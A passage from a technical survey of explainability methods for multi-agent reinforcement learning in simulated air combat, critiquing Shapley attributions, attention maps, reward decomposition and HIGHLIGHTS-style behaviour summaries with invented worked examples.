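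A pilot can learn from this that the data on Red 2 contributed most to the commander's choice to defend, and that the data on Red 1 counted slightly against it. This supports the pilot's first guess, that the commander was responding to the enemy behind.

The 0.15 in the row "R1 and B2" is the probability of a defend order when Red 2's data are *unknown*, which normally means an average over many places where Red 2 could be. It is not the probability if Red 2 had been absent, because the commander would then have received data on the next-closest opponent, Red 3, instead.

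The averages also hide how inputs work together, so a bar chart of the three shares would not show that Blue 2 matters mainly in combination with Red 2. Blue 2's data add only 0.05 when Red 2's data are missing, but 0.25 when they are known.

The shares for defend also do not explain why the commander chose defend over attack in particular. The probabilities of attack, engage and defend always sum to 1, so each group's shares for the three orders sum to zero. Red 2's share for defend is +0.525, so its shares for attack and engage add up to −0.525. An analyst has to calculate the shares for attack as well to find how that total is split between the two.

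Finally, the shares explain the order, not how Blue 1 then flies. Red 2 cannot appear in an attribution of Blue 1's control inputs, because the defend policy receives no data on Red 2.

### What people do with a list of relevant aircraft

Air traffic controllers have tried a display that gives much the same information. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. When an aircraft was selected, the display marked the other aircraft that constrained it. The controllers noticed that one program, Hawk, had marked an aircraft as relevant when the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about faster aircraft catching up with slower ones.

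A pilot could use Shapley shares in the same way. If the largest share belonged to a distant enemy flying away, the pilot would have reason to suspect a fault. But even with the list of relevant aircraft, the controllers could not work out why Hawk kept assigning headings to an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation.

The comparison is also limited. Hawk follows written rules and the other program, Falcon, optimises flight plans, so both determine what is relevant as part of calculating their instructions. A learned policy contains no list of relevant factors, so its Shapley shares have to come from a separate analysis.

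### Estimating the shares, and using them in air combat

Three groups have eight subsets, but 20 separate measurements have more than a million, so analysts estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, usually with a family of methods called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). Saulières distinguishes two versions that researchers have applied to policies: Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, and DeepSHAP, which works only with neural networks. Some researchers, such as Sequeira and Gervasio, instead calculate the values using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The shares then describe the trees, and they describe the policy only as accurately as the trees reproduce it.

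The analyst also needs to calculate separate shares for each control. The compressed-air study attributed the sum of all the policy's outputs at each time step. That may be reasonable for compressors, but it would make little sense for the Swiss low-level policies, whose outputs include aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. If an input moved the ailerons one way and the elevator the other, the two effects could cancel in the sum, giving the input a share near zero even though it greatly changed the flight path.

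Beechey and colleagues warn against confusing a critic's estimate of future reward with behaviour, because an input can affect the estimate without affecting what the aircraft does. The confusion would be easy to spot in the Swiss system, where the critic received the full state during training. An explanation could assign Blue 3 and Red 3 shares of the critic's estimate for Blue 1, although the commander had no data on either aircraft.

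*A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to help pilots understand the uncrewed aircraft flying with them. The method finds the key decision points in a stretch of flight with a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model of how a situation develops over time, and calculates Shapley values only at those points. Limiting the calculation this way is a sensible answer to the problem of the commander's many short orders. The paper also describes ten standard manoeuvres, including dives, loops and barrel rolls, by how speed, heading and height change during each one, so parts of a flight path can have names that pilots know.

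Xiong and colleagues then rebuilt the policy's inputs and reported that the policy performed as well as before. They checked the explanations by removing parts of the input in simulations, which is better evidence than a plausible chart. Still, testing performance over whole engagements mainly shows which inputs a policy can generally do without. An input that matters only for a rare order, such as Blue 1's, could look unnecessary.

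Wang, Tu and colleagues, in *Explainable Basic-Fighter-Maneuver Decision Support Scheme for Piloting Within-Visual-Range Air Combat*, applied SHAP to a system that recommends dogfighting manoeuvres to a human pilot. They built the system from a database of engagements, using the features that pilots rely on when choosing a manoeuvre, so pilots should find it easier to interpret the share of each recommendation that SHAP assigns to each feature. But the system advises only one aircraft, so the study is weak evidence about explaining a team that learned by trial and error.

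### Attention weights

Some networks contain a component called attention, which decides how strongly to draw on each part of the input. Suppose that the commander had one. For each other aircraft j, it would compute a key kⱼ and a value uⱼ from that aircraft's data, and a query q from Blue 1's own. The attention weights and the output would be

αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d) and output = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ,

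where d is the length of the keys. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility, and the network produces them at no extra cost.

Designers of air-combat systems have mostly added attention to improve performance. *Enhancing BVR Air Combat Agent Development With Attention-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2025) uses several parallel attention components, known as heads, in a policy for combat beyond visual range. The policy chooses among tasks that draw on expert knowledge, and attention helps it cope with changing engagement conditions. It trained more efficiently and performed better than three standard algorithms in one-aircraft and multi-aircraft scenarios. Variety among the training opponents was essential for robustness. These results concern performance and provide no evidence that the attention weights explain the policy's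 decisions. The choice among named tasks may be more useful to an analyst, because the policy builds on a Q-learning method and so gives each task a Q-value that the analyst can attribute to the aircraft's observations.

*Maneuver Decision Making for Multi-aircraft Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an attention mechanism to speed up training in three-against-three combat. *Close-range Air Combat Autonomous Maneuver Decision-Making of UAV Based on TD3-Transformer* presents pictures of its attention weights as insight into the aircraft's decision-making logic and as a reason to trust it in critical applications.

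*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes Atari-playing agents in which attention forms a bottleneck, and argues that the attention output lets people directly observe the information behind each action. The bottleneck strengthens this argument because information can't go around the attention component, but many networks have no such restriction.

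Even with a bottleneck, a large weight need not mean a large influence, because the output depends on the values too. Take an invented case in which each value is a single number added to the score for "defend":

| Aircraft | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to "defend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Red 2 | 0.70 | 0.1 | +0.07 |
| Blue 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | +0.40 |

An attention map would show Red 2 as by far the most important aircraft, although Blue 2 contributes almost six times as much. It also could not show that Red 1 counted against defending, because attention weights are never negative.

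Real networks may also have several attention heads, so the analyst has to decide which to show. *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) displays four heads from battles in StarCraft II. One head gives its largest weights to a medical unit and to units with low health, which the paper interprets as a pattern of injury and rescue, but other heads show different patterns. The paper calls the visualisation superficial.

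*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) presents colour maps of the weights in one head of a drone's network, chosen from those inspected because its weights were concentrated in matching parts of two images. According to the paper, the weights describe how the network combines features, not the probability that two image regions match. The paper rescales each map separately, so the same colour can stand for different weights in different maps.

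Attention in later layers is even harder to interpret. In *Optimizing Energy and Data Collection in UAV-aided IoT Networks* (2026), a civilian drone receives a map, data on itself and on ground devices, and a setting for how to balance its two objectives. The second attention layer puts most of its weight on the devices at one extreme of this setting, and almost all of it on the setting itself at the other. The paper concludes that the network filters out irrelevant map information. But the first layer may already have mixed map information into the other inputs, so a low weight on the map in the second layer does not prove that the map had no effect.

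Two newer approaches try to build explanations into the network. In *Learning to Explain*, Ji et al. (2025) trained Atari agents both to play well and to produce explanations that match human annotations. Users rated these explanations as closer to human ones, but the training rewarded that similarity, so it isn't evidence that the agents make decisions as people do.

*Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the usual hidden layers with readable linear combinations that connect an agent's observations to its actions. The modified networks performed better than the originals in simulated multi-agent tasks, and the paper also assesses how faithful the explanations are. For a team like Blue, this approach looks more promising than attention maps because the displayed connections produce the action.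 However, the modified network would have to be in place before training, and the reported tests did not involve air combat.

### Influence over several seconds

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* tested PEIM, its display of recent decisions and influential inputs, on already trained teams in StarCraft II. The display made it possible to pick out individual habits, such as fleeing and choosing targets, and joint ones, such as grouping together and concentrating fire on one enemy.

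For Blue 1, such a display might show Red 2's share rising from 0.10 to 0.50 over three seconds, which would suggest a growing threat. A sudden jump might instead mean that a different aircraft had become the second-closest opponent. The display should show positive and negative shares separately, because an input that pushed strongly towards defend and then equally strongly away from it would otherwise cancel out in the average.

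PEIM's results show that people can recognise tactics in the display. The results are weaker evidence that the highlighted inputs caused those tactics, because viewers can often recognise fleeing or concentrated fire from the aircraft's movements alone.

A pattern may also be specific to one network. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) trained four drone policies independently, and all four responded most to the nearest edges of obstacles. This suggests that the habit came from the task rather than from an accident of one training run. Similarly, if several separately trained commanders all gave Red 2 the largest share, Blue 1's order would be less likely to be an accident.

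### Impossible aircraft

Calculating a Shapley value requires estimating what the policy would do without some of its inputs. The network needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to choose substitutes for the missing ones. This is unusually difficult in air combat because the measurements depend on each other.

The angle between two aircraft's headings, for example, can't be smaller than the difference between ATA and AA. Blue 1 has an ATA of 20° and an AA of 30° to Red 1, so their headings differ by at least 10° (and at most 50°). Suppose the policy receives all three angles, with a heading difference of 40°. If the analyst replaces only the ATA, with a value of 150° from another engagement, the heading difference would have to be at least 120°, but the input still gives 40°. No two aircraft could be in this position, so the network was never trained on anything like it, and its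 output there is weak evidence of how it behaves in flight.

Grouping all the data on one aircraft, as in the worked example, avoids such contradictions within a group but not between groups. For example, if the commander's first set of inputs always describes the nearest opponent, replacing Red 1's data with data on an aircraft 9 km away makes the "nearest" opponent farther away than Red 2, which is at 6 km.

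The alternative is to fill the gaps only with values that occur together with the known ones. Beechey and colleagues mainly do this, averaging the policy's behaviour over the situations it encounters that match the known inputs. This avoids impossible combinations, but an input that the network ignores can receive a share just because it is correlated with one that the network uses. For instance, if enemies behind an aircraft tend to be fast, Red 2's speed could receive a share even though the commander uses only Red 2's position.

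Filling the gaps independently shows what the network's calculation depends on, but it can produce impossible situations. Filling them with matching values shows what information the inputs carried, but this requires enough matching situations, and there may be few with one enemy just ahead, another closing in from behind and a teammate 5 km away. An explanation should therefore state which method the analyst used and how many recorded situations it is based on.

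### Compared with what?

Shapley shares divide the difference between the actual decision and a baseline, so they depend on the baseline. In the worked example the baseline is 0.20. Averaging over all the MA-SPO commander's orders in three-against-three combat would give a baseline near 0.04, the commander's usual rate of defend orders. The shares would then sum to 0.76 instead of 0.60.

The order of importance can also change. Suppose the analyst uses only situations in which a second enemy is already behind the aircraft, and the baseline rises to 0.70. The shares might then be −0.08 for Red 1, +0.05 for Red 2 and +0.13 for Blue 2, which sum to the remaining 0.10. Blue 2 now looks like the main reason, although the network and its decision are the same. The first calculation explains why the commander chose defend here more than it usually does, which is probably what a pilot wants to know.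 The second explains why it did so more than it usually does with an enemy behind, which may be more useful to a developer studying how the commander handles such threats.

Replacing missing inputs with zero is a common shortcut that can be a serious mistake in air combat. If the inputs are in ordinary units, a distance, ATA and AA of zero mean that the aircraft is directly behind the enemy and pointing straight at it, at zero distance, not that the enemy is absent. Beechey and colleagues point out more generally that a policy has no reason to treat a placeholder as missing data unless it was trained to.

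Memory also makes an order harder to trace. A commander like the two-dimensional one may give an order partly because of where Red 2 was some seconds earlier. An analyst who holds the memory fixed and attributes the order only to current measurements would miss that influence. Treating the memory as an extra input would at least show how much it contributed to the order, though not which past observations were responsible.

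### A teammate's share is not cooperation

Blue 2's share of +0.15 could suggest that Blue 1 is acting as a decoy so that Blue 2 can shoot. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) draws a similar conclusion from attention maps of a StarCraft II battle. Three units of the same type always give higher weights to each other than to their other allies, which the paper takes as a sign of cooperation. But attention in that system helps to calculate an additional reward for training. The weights may show how the training method encouraged the units to behave, but they do not record what each unit responded to when it acted.

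A Shapley share for Blue 2 is more relevant evidence because it comes from the commander itself, but it has several possible explanations that don't involve helping Blue 2. Blue 2's position may help the commander predict where the enemies will go. The commander may have learned that aircraft close to a teammate survive longer when they turn away. Or Blue 2 may get a share only because its position is correlated with Red 2's. To call Blue 1 a decoy, one would need to show at least that the commander stops giving the order when Blue 2 is in no position to shoot.

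## Splitting the reward to show what an aircraft is pursuing

Attribution can show that data on Blue 2 raised the probability of a defend order, but not whether the order was mainly for Blue 1's survival or Blue 2's. Reward decomposition addresses that question by keeping the parts of the reward separate, so an analyst can compare how much of each part an action is expected to bring. These expectations are learned estimates of future reward and can be wrong.

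### One Q-value for each part

An ordinary Q-value combines all the expected rewards into a single number. If "defend" has a higher Q-value than "attack", an analyst can't tell whether defending is safer or leads to more kills later.

Suppose, though, that the reward is a sum of parts, such as one for kills and one for losses. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the Q-value divides in the same way:

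Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a).

Each Q_c is the expected return from reward part c alone. A separate network, or a separate output of a shared one, learns each Q_c. The policy adds up these values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

The technique is older than its use for explanation. Russell and Zimdars divided Q-values among several learners in 2003, and van Seijen and colleagues split the reward in 2017 to speed up training. This can help because each part typically depends on only some of the inputs, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed using the parts to explain decisions and found the 2017 method unsuitable for that.

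The problem with the 2017 method was that it updated each part as if the learner would next do whatever was best for that part. For Blue 1, it would update the kill part as if Blue 1 would attack next, and the survival part as if Blue 1 would defend next. The total would then include both the kills from attacking and the safety from defending, although Blue 1 can't do both.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use one next action for all the parts, namely the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′:

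a⁺ = argmaxₐ′ Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[ r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ], for every part c.

The updates for all the parts add up to the ordinary Q-learning correction, so in principle splitting the reward doesn't change the learned behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the total converges to the optimal Q-value and each part to its correct share when the values are stored in a table, but their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

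They also compared the two updates in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. With the 2017 method, the learner moved to the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its value estimate for gold still included gold it could pick up later if it didn't end the episode by taking the treasure, but the learner never went for the gold either. With the shared next action, the learner found the best route and its separate values came close to the exact ones.

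Splitting the reward makes learning harder because the network has more to predict. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to actor-critic systems and tested it on eight control tasks. A simple version performed clearly worse than the original with an undivided reward, but two changes to the training closed the gap. The loss of performance therefore seems avoidable, at least in tasks of that size.

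### Comparing two actions

With the parts in hand, an analyst can subtract one action's values from another's:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive Δ_c is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list a reward difference explanation. Because a long list can overwhelm people, they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of positive reasons that together outweigh all the negative ones.

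Their test on a simulated lunar lander shows what a developer can learn this way. Near the landing pad, small bonuses for low speed and closeness to the pad decided which engine the lander fired. Designers had added these bonuses only to guide learning, and one would expect the penalty for crashing to matter more. Because the lander landed well, a developer could not have discovered this from its performance.

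Only a minority of works still use reward decomposition. Saulières counts 10 that explain a policy by the rewards it is expected to bring, many of them using reward decomposition, and 16 that describe the situations the policy is expected to lead to.

### A single fighter in two dimensions

*Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to dogfights between two aircraft. It extends *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, a two-page 2023 paper that BAE Systems funded. The group had earlier trained a policy in three dimensions and let it fight itself from symmetrical starts. They wanted explanations because one side did better than the other for no obvious reason. They then moved to two dimensions, partly to make the decisions easier to interpret.

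In the simplified simulator, each aircraft moves in two dimensions at 100 to 250 metres per second. Each of the policy's nine actions combines a speed option (slow down, keep speed or speed up) with a turning option (turn left, fly straight or turn right). The policy receives only relative measurements, such as the distance and angles between the aircraft, to resemble what a pilot can perceive.

The reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

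R = 0.4 R(ATA) + 0.4 R(AA) + 0.2 R(distance).

The first part of the reward is for pointing at the target, the second is for being behind it, and the third is for being close enough to shoot but not dangerously close. No part covers kills or being shot down. A separate network learns each part, and every training engagement starts from a random position against an opponent that moves at random.

One recorded decision shows both the method's appeal and a problem with it. With the enemy in front and within firing range, the aircraft slowed down and turned right. Saldiran and colleagues explain this choice by its high ATA and AA values, which mean the aircraft should end up pointing at the enemy and staying behind it. However, all nine actions had nearly the same values. The researchers had expected speeding up while turning right to score lower, because it would carry the aircraft out in front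 of its enemy.

This may be because a Q-value assumes that the aircraft returns to its policy after the one action and can correct a poor choice at the next step. When each action lasts only a moment, even a bad one barely lowers the expected reward. Listing the values of the chosen action then hardly explains why the aircraft preferred it.

### Four tactical regions

The values also jumped between situations close together in time, which made them hard to follow during a fight. Saldiran and colleagues therefore averaged them over four regions defined by the two angles. The last column of this table gives the part with the largest share in one quarter of their diagram, at a distance of 2,000 metres.

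| Region | Definition | Dominant part |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | ATA up to 90°, unless head-on | ATA |
| Head-on | ATA up to 45° and AA at least 135° | ATA |
| Neutral | ATA above 90° and AA below 90° | AA |
| Defensive | Both angles above 90° | ATA |

For reward part c and region T, the relative contribution is the part's share of the total:

C_c(T) = average over situations s in T of [ Q_c(s, π(s)) / Σₖ Qₖ(s, π(s)) ],

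where π(s) is the action that the policy takes. The dominant part is the one whose contribution is largest in absolute value. Saldiran and colleagues also draw the shares as a colour map, with red for ATA, green for AA and blue for distance, so a white area means that all three are about equal. With only three primary colours, the map can't show a fourth part.

These regions are broad. If ATA is 80° and AA is 170°, the enemy is pointing almost straight at the aircraft while the aircraft points well away from it. A pilot would call this defensive, but the definitions count it as offensive. An average over the offensive region therefore mixes tail chases with situations where the enemy is about to shoot.

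The shares did not match the training weights. In the head-on and defensive regions, AA contributed about as much as distance, although its weight was twice as large. The researchers conclude that the weights did not fully carry over to the trained policy. Reading an aircraft's priorities from its reward function can therefore mislead, but the mismatch does not necessarily mean that training went wrong. A Q-value depends on how much of each reward the aircraft can collect, as well as on the reward's weight. Getting behind an opponent is harder than reaching a good distance from it, so the aircraft may collect the AA reward less often.

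Saldiran and colleagues also compare the dominant parts of the reward with what a human operator might want. They suggest that in the defensive region a human would give more weight to AA, and so to getting behind the enemy, than to pointing at it. This is the researchers' own view, so a developer could ask pilots about the difference but would not yet have grounds to treat it as a fault.

### Mirror images

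The strongest findings concern symmetry. Mirroring a fight left to right doesn't change the tactical problem, so the policy should value both versions the same way. Saldiran and colleagues checked this by giving each angle a sign for its direction and comparing matching regions. In one pair of neutral regions, AA was dominant on both sides, but the three shares differed.

The researchers attribute such differences to an imbalance in training, possibly caused by the random starting positions. More specifically, the policy probably had less practice at long distances, because the starting positions in training extended only 1,000 metres in either direction. This would fit their results, in which the differences shrank as the distance fell from 2,000 to 500 metres. If the policy did have less practice at long distances, the table of dominant parts describes it where its estimates are least reliable.

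Two simulated fights show the effect on behaviour. In both, the aircraft began 1,000 metres apart at 150 metres per second, and the target flew straight ahead. ATA was −135° and AA was 45° in the first fight, and they were 135° and −45° in the second.

From the first starting position, the aircraft turned sharply left, sped up and closed in. The ATA part dominated during the turn, and the distance part's share grew as the aircraft approached.

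From the second start, the aircraft turned sharply right and then hung back. After 20 seconds, slowing down had the highest total, mainly because of the AA part. The distance part alone favoured speeding up and turning left.

Saldiran and colleagues take this contradiction as a sign of a faulty policy, and say that nobody could have found the fault without reward decomposition. Calling the policy faulty is reasonable, but the contradiction is weak evidence for it. Slowing down helps an aircraft stay behind its target and speeding up helps it get within range, so the two parts of the reward can conflict even in a good policy. The better evidence is that the aircraft closed in from one starting position but not from its mirror image, which anyone replaying the two fights could see. The decomposition showed where to look for the fault, in the balance between AA and distance at long range.

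In a third fight, the policy flew both aircraft, which started from equally good positions. Blue kept its attacking position better than Red until both were turning as hard as they could and neither gained. Again, one side had an advantage that the starting positions did not explain.

### A large part may have no influence

The relative contribution measures how large a part is, but the aircraft's decision depends on how much that part differs between actions. Suppose the distance part is 5.0 for every action, and the ATA part is 2.0 for turning left and 1.0 for turning right. Distance makes up more than 70 percent of the total for turning left, but the aircraft turns left only because of ATA. This is a serious weakness in the table of dominant parts, especially since Saldiran and colleagues found little difference between actions in the case they examined.

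MacGlashan and colleagues offer a better measure for continuous controls such as a rudder. They remove part i from the total, leaving Q₋ᵢ, and measure how far this changes the direction in which the policy would adjust its action:

Iᵢ = ‖ ∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ ‖.

Since Q − Q₋ᵢ is the removed part, its influence is how steeply that part changes with the action. A large part that doesn't change with the action has zero influence. The most influential part can change during a run, and a pilot would want to know when it does. In a simulated walking robot, the reward for moving forward had the most influence for most of a run, but the penalty for falling had the most when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when an obstacle stopped it from moving forward.

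When a commander has only three orders to choose from, an analyst can remove one part of the reward at a time and check whether a different order then ranks highest.

### Extending the split to a team

Suppose that designers retrain the commander of the worked engagement with a third reward part, a penalty for losing teammates, and that a network learns a Q-value for each part. These invented values are for Blue 1 at the moment of the order:

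| Reward part | Attack | Engage | Defend | Defend minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own survival | −2.5 | −1.9 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Kills | +1.8 | +1.3 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Teammates' survival | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **−1.6** | **−1.5** | **−1.1** | **+0.5** |

Defending scores 1.2 points lower than attacking on expected kills but 1.5 points higher on own survival, because it puts Blue 1 at less risk. That advantage alone outweighs the loss, so it is the whole minimal sufficient explanation. The commander would choose to attack if the own-survival part were removed, but would still choose to defend if either of the other two parts were removed instead.

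The pilot suspected that Blue 1 was a decoy. Defending does help Blue 2 and Blue 3 slightly, but the order would have been the same without that benefit. If Blue 1's own advantage were only 1.1, the advantage to its teammates would determine the order, and the decoy explanation would have some support.

Showing each part as a percentage of the total would have given a different impression. For the defend order, the percentages are 91 for own survival, −55 for kills and 64 for teammates' survival. The last figure suggests that Blue 1 gives its teammates' survival a lot of weight under this order, but that part barely differs between the orders. Percentages can also become very large when rewards and penalties nearly cancel, because the total is then close to zero.

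The tactical regions also need rethinking for a team. Blue 1 is in the offensive region with respect to Red 1, but if Red 2 is pointing at it from behind, Blue 1 is also in the defensive region with respect to Red 2. The commander receives data on two opponents, so the four regions become 16 combinations, some of which may occur too rarely for a reliable average.

Outside air combat, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses reward decomposition in a cooperative team of agents that adjust video encoding. The mathematics therefore extends to cooperating learners, but these agents have no opponents, so the study doesn't show how stable the separate values would be when an enemy team is also adapting. *COSAC* (2026) splits the reward by team member rather than by kind, modelling the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent.

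### Getting the values from an existing commander

The commander in the Swiss three-dimensional system does not choose orders by comparing Q-values, so it has none to read off. An analyst could estimate them by restoring the saved situation in the simulator, forcing the commander to give one order, letting the policies continue, and adding up the kill and loss rewards separately. Repeating this many times for each order would produce a table like the one above.

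With a 5-point penalty for a loss, 1,000 runs per order would give the difference in own survival with a standard error of about 0.1, which is precise enough for a difference of 1.5. But if an order lasts only 0.15 seconds, the true difference could be a hundred times smaller, and measuring it would take hundreds of thousands of runs. It would make more sense to hold each order for a few seconds and say in the explanation that this is a longer commitment than the commander actually made.

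Such a table shows the consequences of an order, which may not be why the commander chose it. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that separate Q-values are less closely linked to decisions when training adjusts the policy using the returns it actually received, as PPO-type methods largely do. The link is direct in the system of Saldiran and colleagues, because the policy adds the separate Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

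Even a direct link doesn't show which observation made defending look safer. Red 2 doesn't appear in any of the parts in the table. An analyst could find out by combining methods, for instance by calculating Shapley shares for the own-survival difference instead of for the probability of the order. Saulières lists several studies that pair reward decomposition with another kind of explanation.

The separate values also do not predict what a different reward would produce. Setting the own-survival part to zero makes attack the best order in the table, but the remaining values are still based on the team following its present policy from the next step on. A team trained without any penalty for losses would fly differently throughout and probably reach different situations.

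### Rewards that resist splitting

The method works only if the reward is a sum. The term 180 − ATA − AA, from the one-against-one F-16 system, separates into an ATA part and an AA part. The reward for the Swiss engage policy can't be split this way because it multiplies its factors for roll, distance and the two angles. When one factor is near zero, the others hardly affect the reward, so no factor has a fixed share of it. Designers could replace the product with a sum, but an aircraft could then earn a good score for being at the right distance while pointing the wrong way.

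With a sparse reward, the problem is instead that splitting it may add little to the Q-value. If a team receives 1 point for winning and −1 for losing, the only parts to compare may be the chance of winning and the chance of losing. Splitting the Swiss commander's reward into kills and losses is only slightly more informative.

Analysts can sometimes split such a reward further without changing its total, so the team has the same reason to behave as before. The penalty for losing Blue 1 could have one part for being shot down by the nearest enemy, one for being shot down by any other enemy, and one for crashing. The simulator would have to record who fired each fatal shot. If most of the own-survival advantage of defending came from the part for other enemies, this would support the pilot's explanation that the order was a response to Red 2.

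Finer parts represent rarer events, however, so a network has fewer examples from which to learn them. Some errors are easy to catch, because a part that contains only penalties can never have a positive value. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates for such parts under the 2017 method and traced them to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. MacGlashan and colleagues also found positive estimates, for a crash penalty, and corrected them by constraining the sign.

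Other errors show up only when the estimates are compared with what happened. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that their lander's predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, when it should have risen as the reward drew nearer. The simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and the lander had no input showing how long the wait had lasted. Adding an input for the time since the lander stopped moving largely fixed the prediction. A similar gap could affect Blue 1, because the commander receives no data on Blue 3 and may therefore misjudge the risk to its teammates.

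The totals also don't show when the reward is expected. An own-survival value of −1.0 could mean a moderate danger in the next five seconds or a greater one much later, reduced by the discount factor. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that predicts an action's outcomes separately for each future time step, both for the action the policy chose and for those it rejected. For Blue 1, this could distinguish an order to escape an immediate shot from an order to avoid being trapped between two enemies half a minute later.

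## Summarising tactics across many engagements

Attribution and reward decomposition explain one decision at a time. A mission planner about to send out a team like Blue needs to know what the team usually does, and has no time to replay thousands of engagements. A behaviour summary condenses them into a few selected clips, a chart of who did what in which order, or a set of rules that imitates the policy. Researchers developed almost all of these methods on video games and grid worlds, so applying their results to air combat requires caution.

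### Choosing which moments to show

Football scouts don't watch every minute of every match, and Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, apply the same idea to software agents. They consider a moment worth showing if the choice of action matters a great deal there, and they measure this as the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

These invented Q-values for a commander show what the formula selects:

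| Situation | Attack | Engage | Defend | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy ahead, almost in gun range | +3.0 | +1.8 | +0.2 | 2.8 |
| Enemy behind, almost in gun range | −4.5 | −4.4 | −2.9 | 1.6 |
| Blue 1 in the worked engagement | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| All enemies far away | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| Caught between two enemies in gun range | −4.8 | −4.8 | −4.7 | 0.1 |

A summary with room for two clips would show the top two rows and leave out Blue 1's order and the bottom row. In the bottom row, the gap is small because the aircraft will almost certainly be shot down whatever the commander orders, but a planner would want to know how often the team gets into this situation.

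While the simulation runs, the algorithm keeps a short list of the most important situations so far. A new situation replaces the least important one on the list if its gap is larger. Each clip includes the steps around the important moment for context. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games. Forty orders from the Swiss commander might last only six seconds, so a planner would need longer clips. Important situations often resemble each other, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one on the list instead of the least important one.

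Amir and Amir tested the clips with three agents that played Pac-Man, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The clips from the start of play made the best agent look reckless. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, and the more varied version helped people tell apart the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to distinguish.

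People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, they were clearly better at choosing between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips, but they felt no more certain. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise how much it leaves out. A planner who watches five impressive clips of Blue could also overlook how much they leave out.

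*From Actions to Words* (2025), a study of written summaries, still used HIGHLIGHTS as its standard of comparison, but the clips HIGHLIGHTS selects are one-sided. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes them as representative of an agent's best performance, and argues that people also need to understand the agent's limitations. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a situation with a large gap is not necessarily a good example of what the agent is trying to reach.

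A more serious problem for military use is that the gap is calculated from the agent's own Q-values. If a commander learned to underestimate some danger, its Q-values in situations involving it may differ little between orders, and the summary will then omit the situations where the commander is wrong. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

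They also warn that the formula makes little sense when many actions are possible, because a competent agent would never consider the worst one. The commander has only three orders for each aircraft, so the formula could work there. For the stick and rudder, the worst action near the ground is usually to fly into it, so every moment at low altitude would look important. The Swiss commander has no Q-values, and estimating them by repeated simulation for every recorded moment would take a lot of computation.

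### Charts of who does what

Clips can't show how often something happens. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count events over many runs instead. Their method is for teams under central control and has four steps:

1. The user defines yes-or-no features, such as "victim found" or "fire out". Situations with the same answers for every agent become one abstract situation.
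2. The software runs the team and counts how often each abstract situation leads to each other one, which gives a probability for every transition.
3. It finds the most probable path from the start to the completed mission. The probability of a path is a product, but the negative logarithms of its factors add up like distances, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it.
4. It keeps only the steps at which agents complete tasks, and draws a chart with one row per agent.

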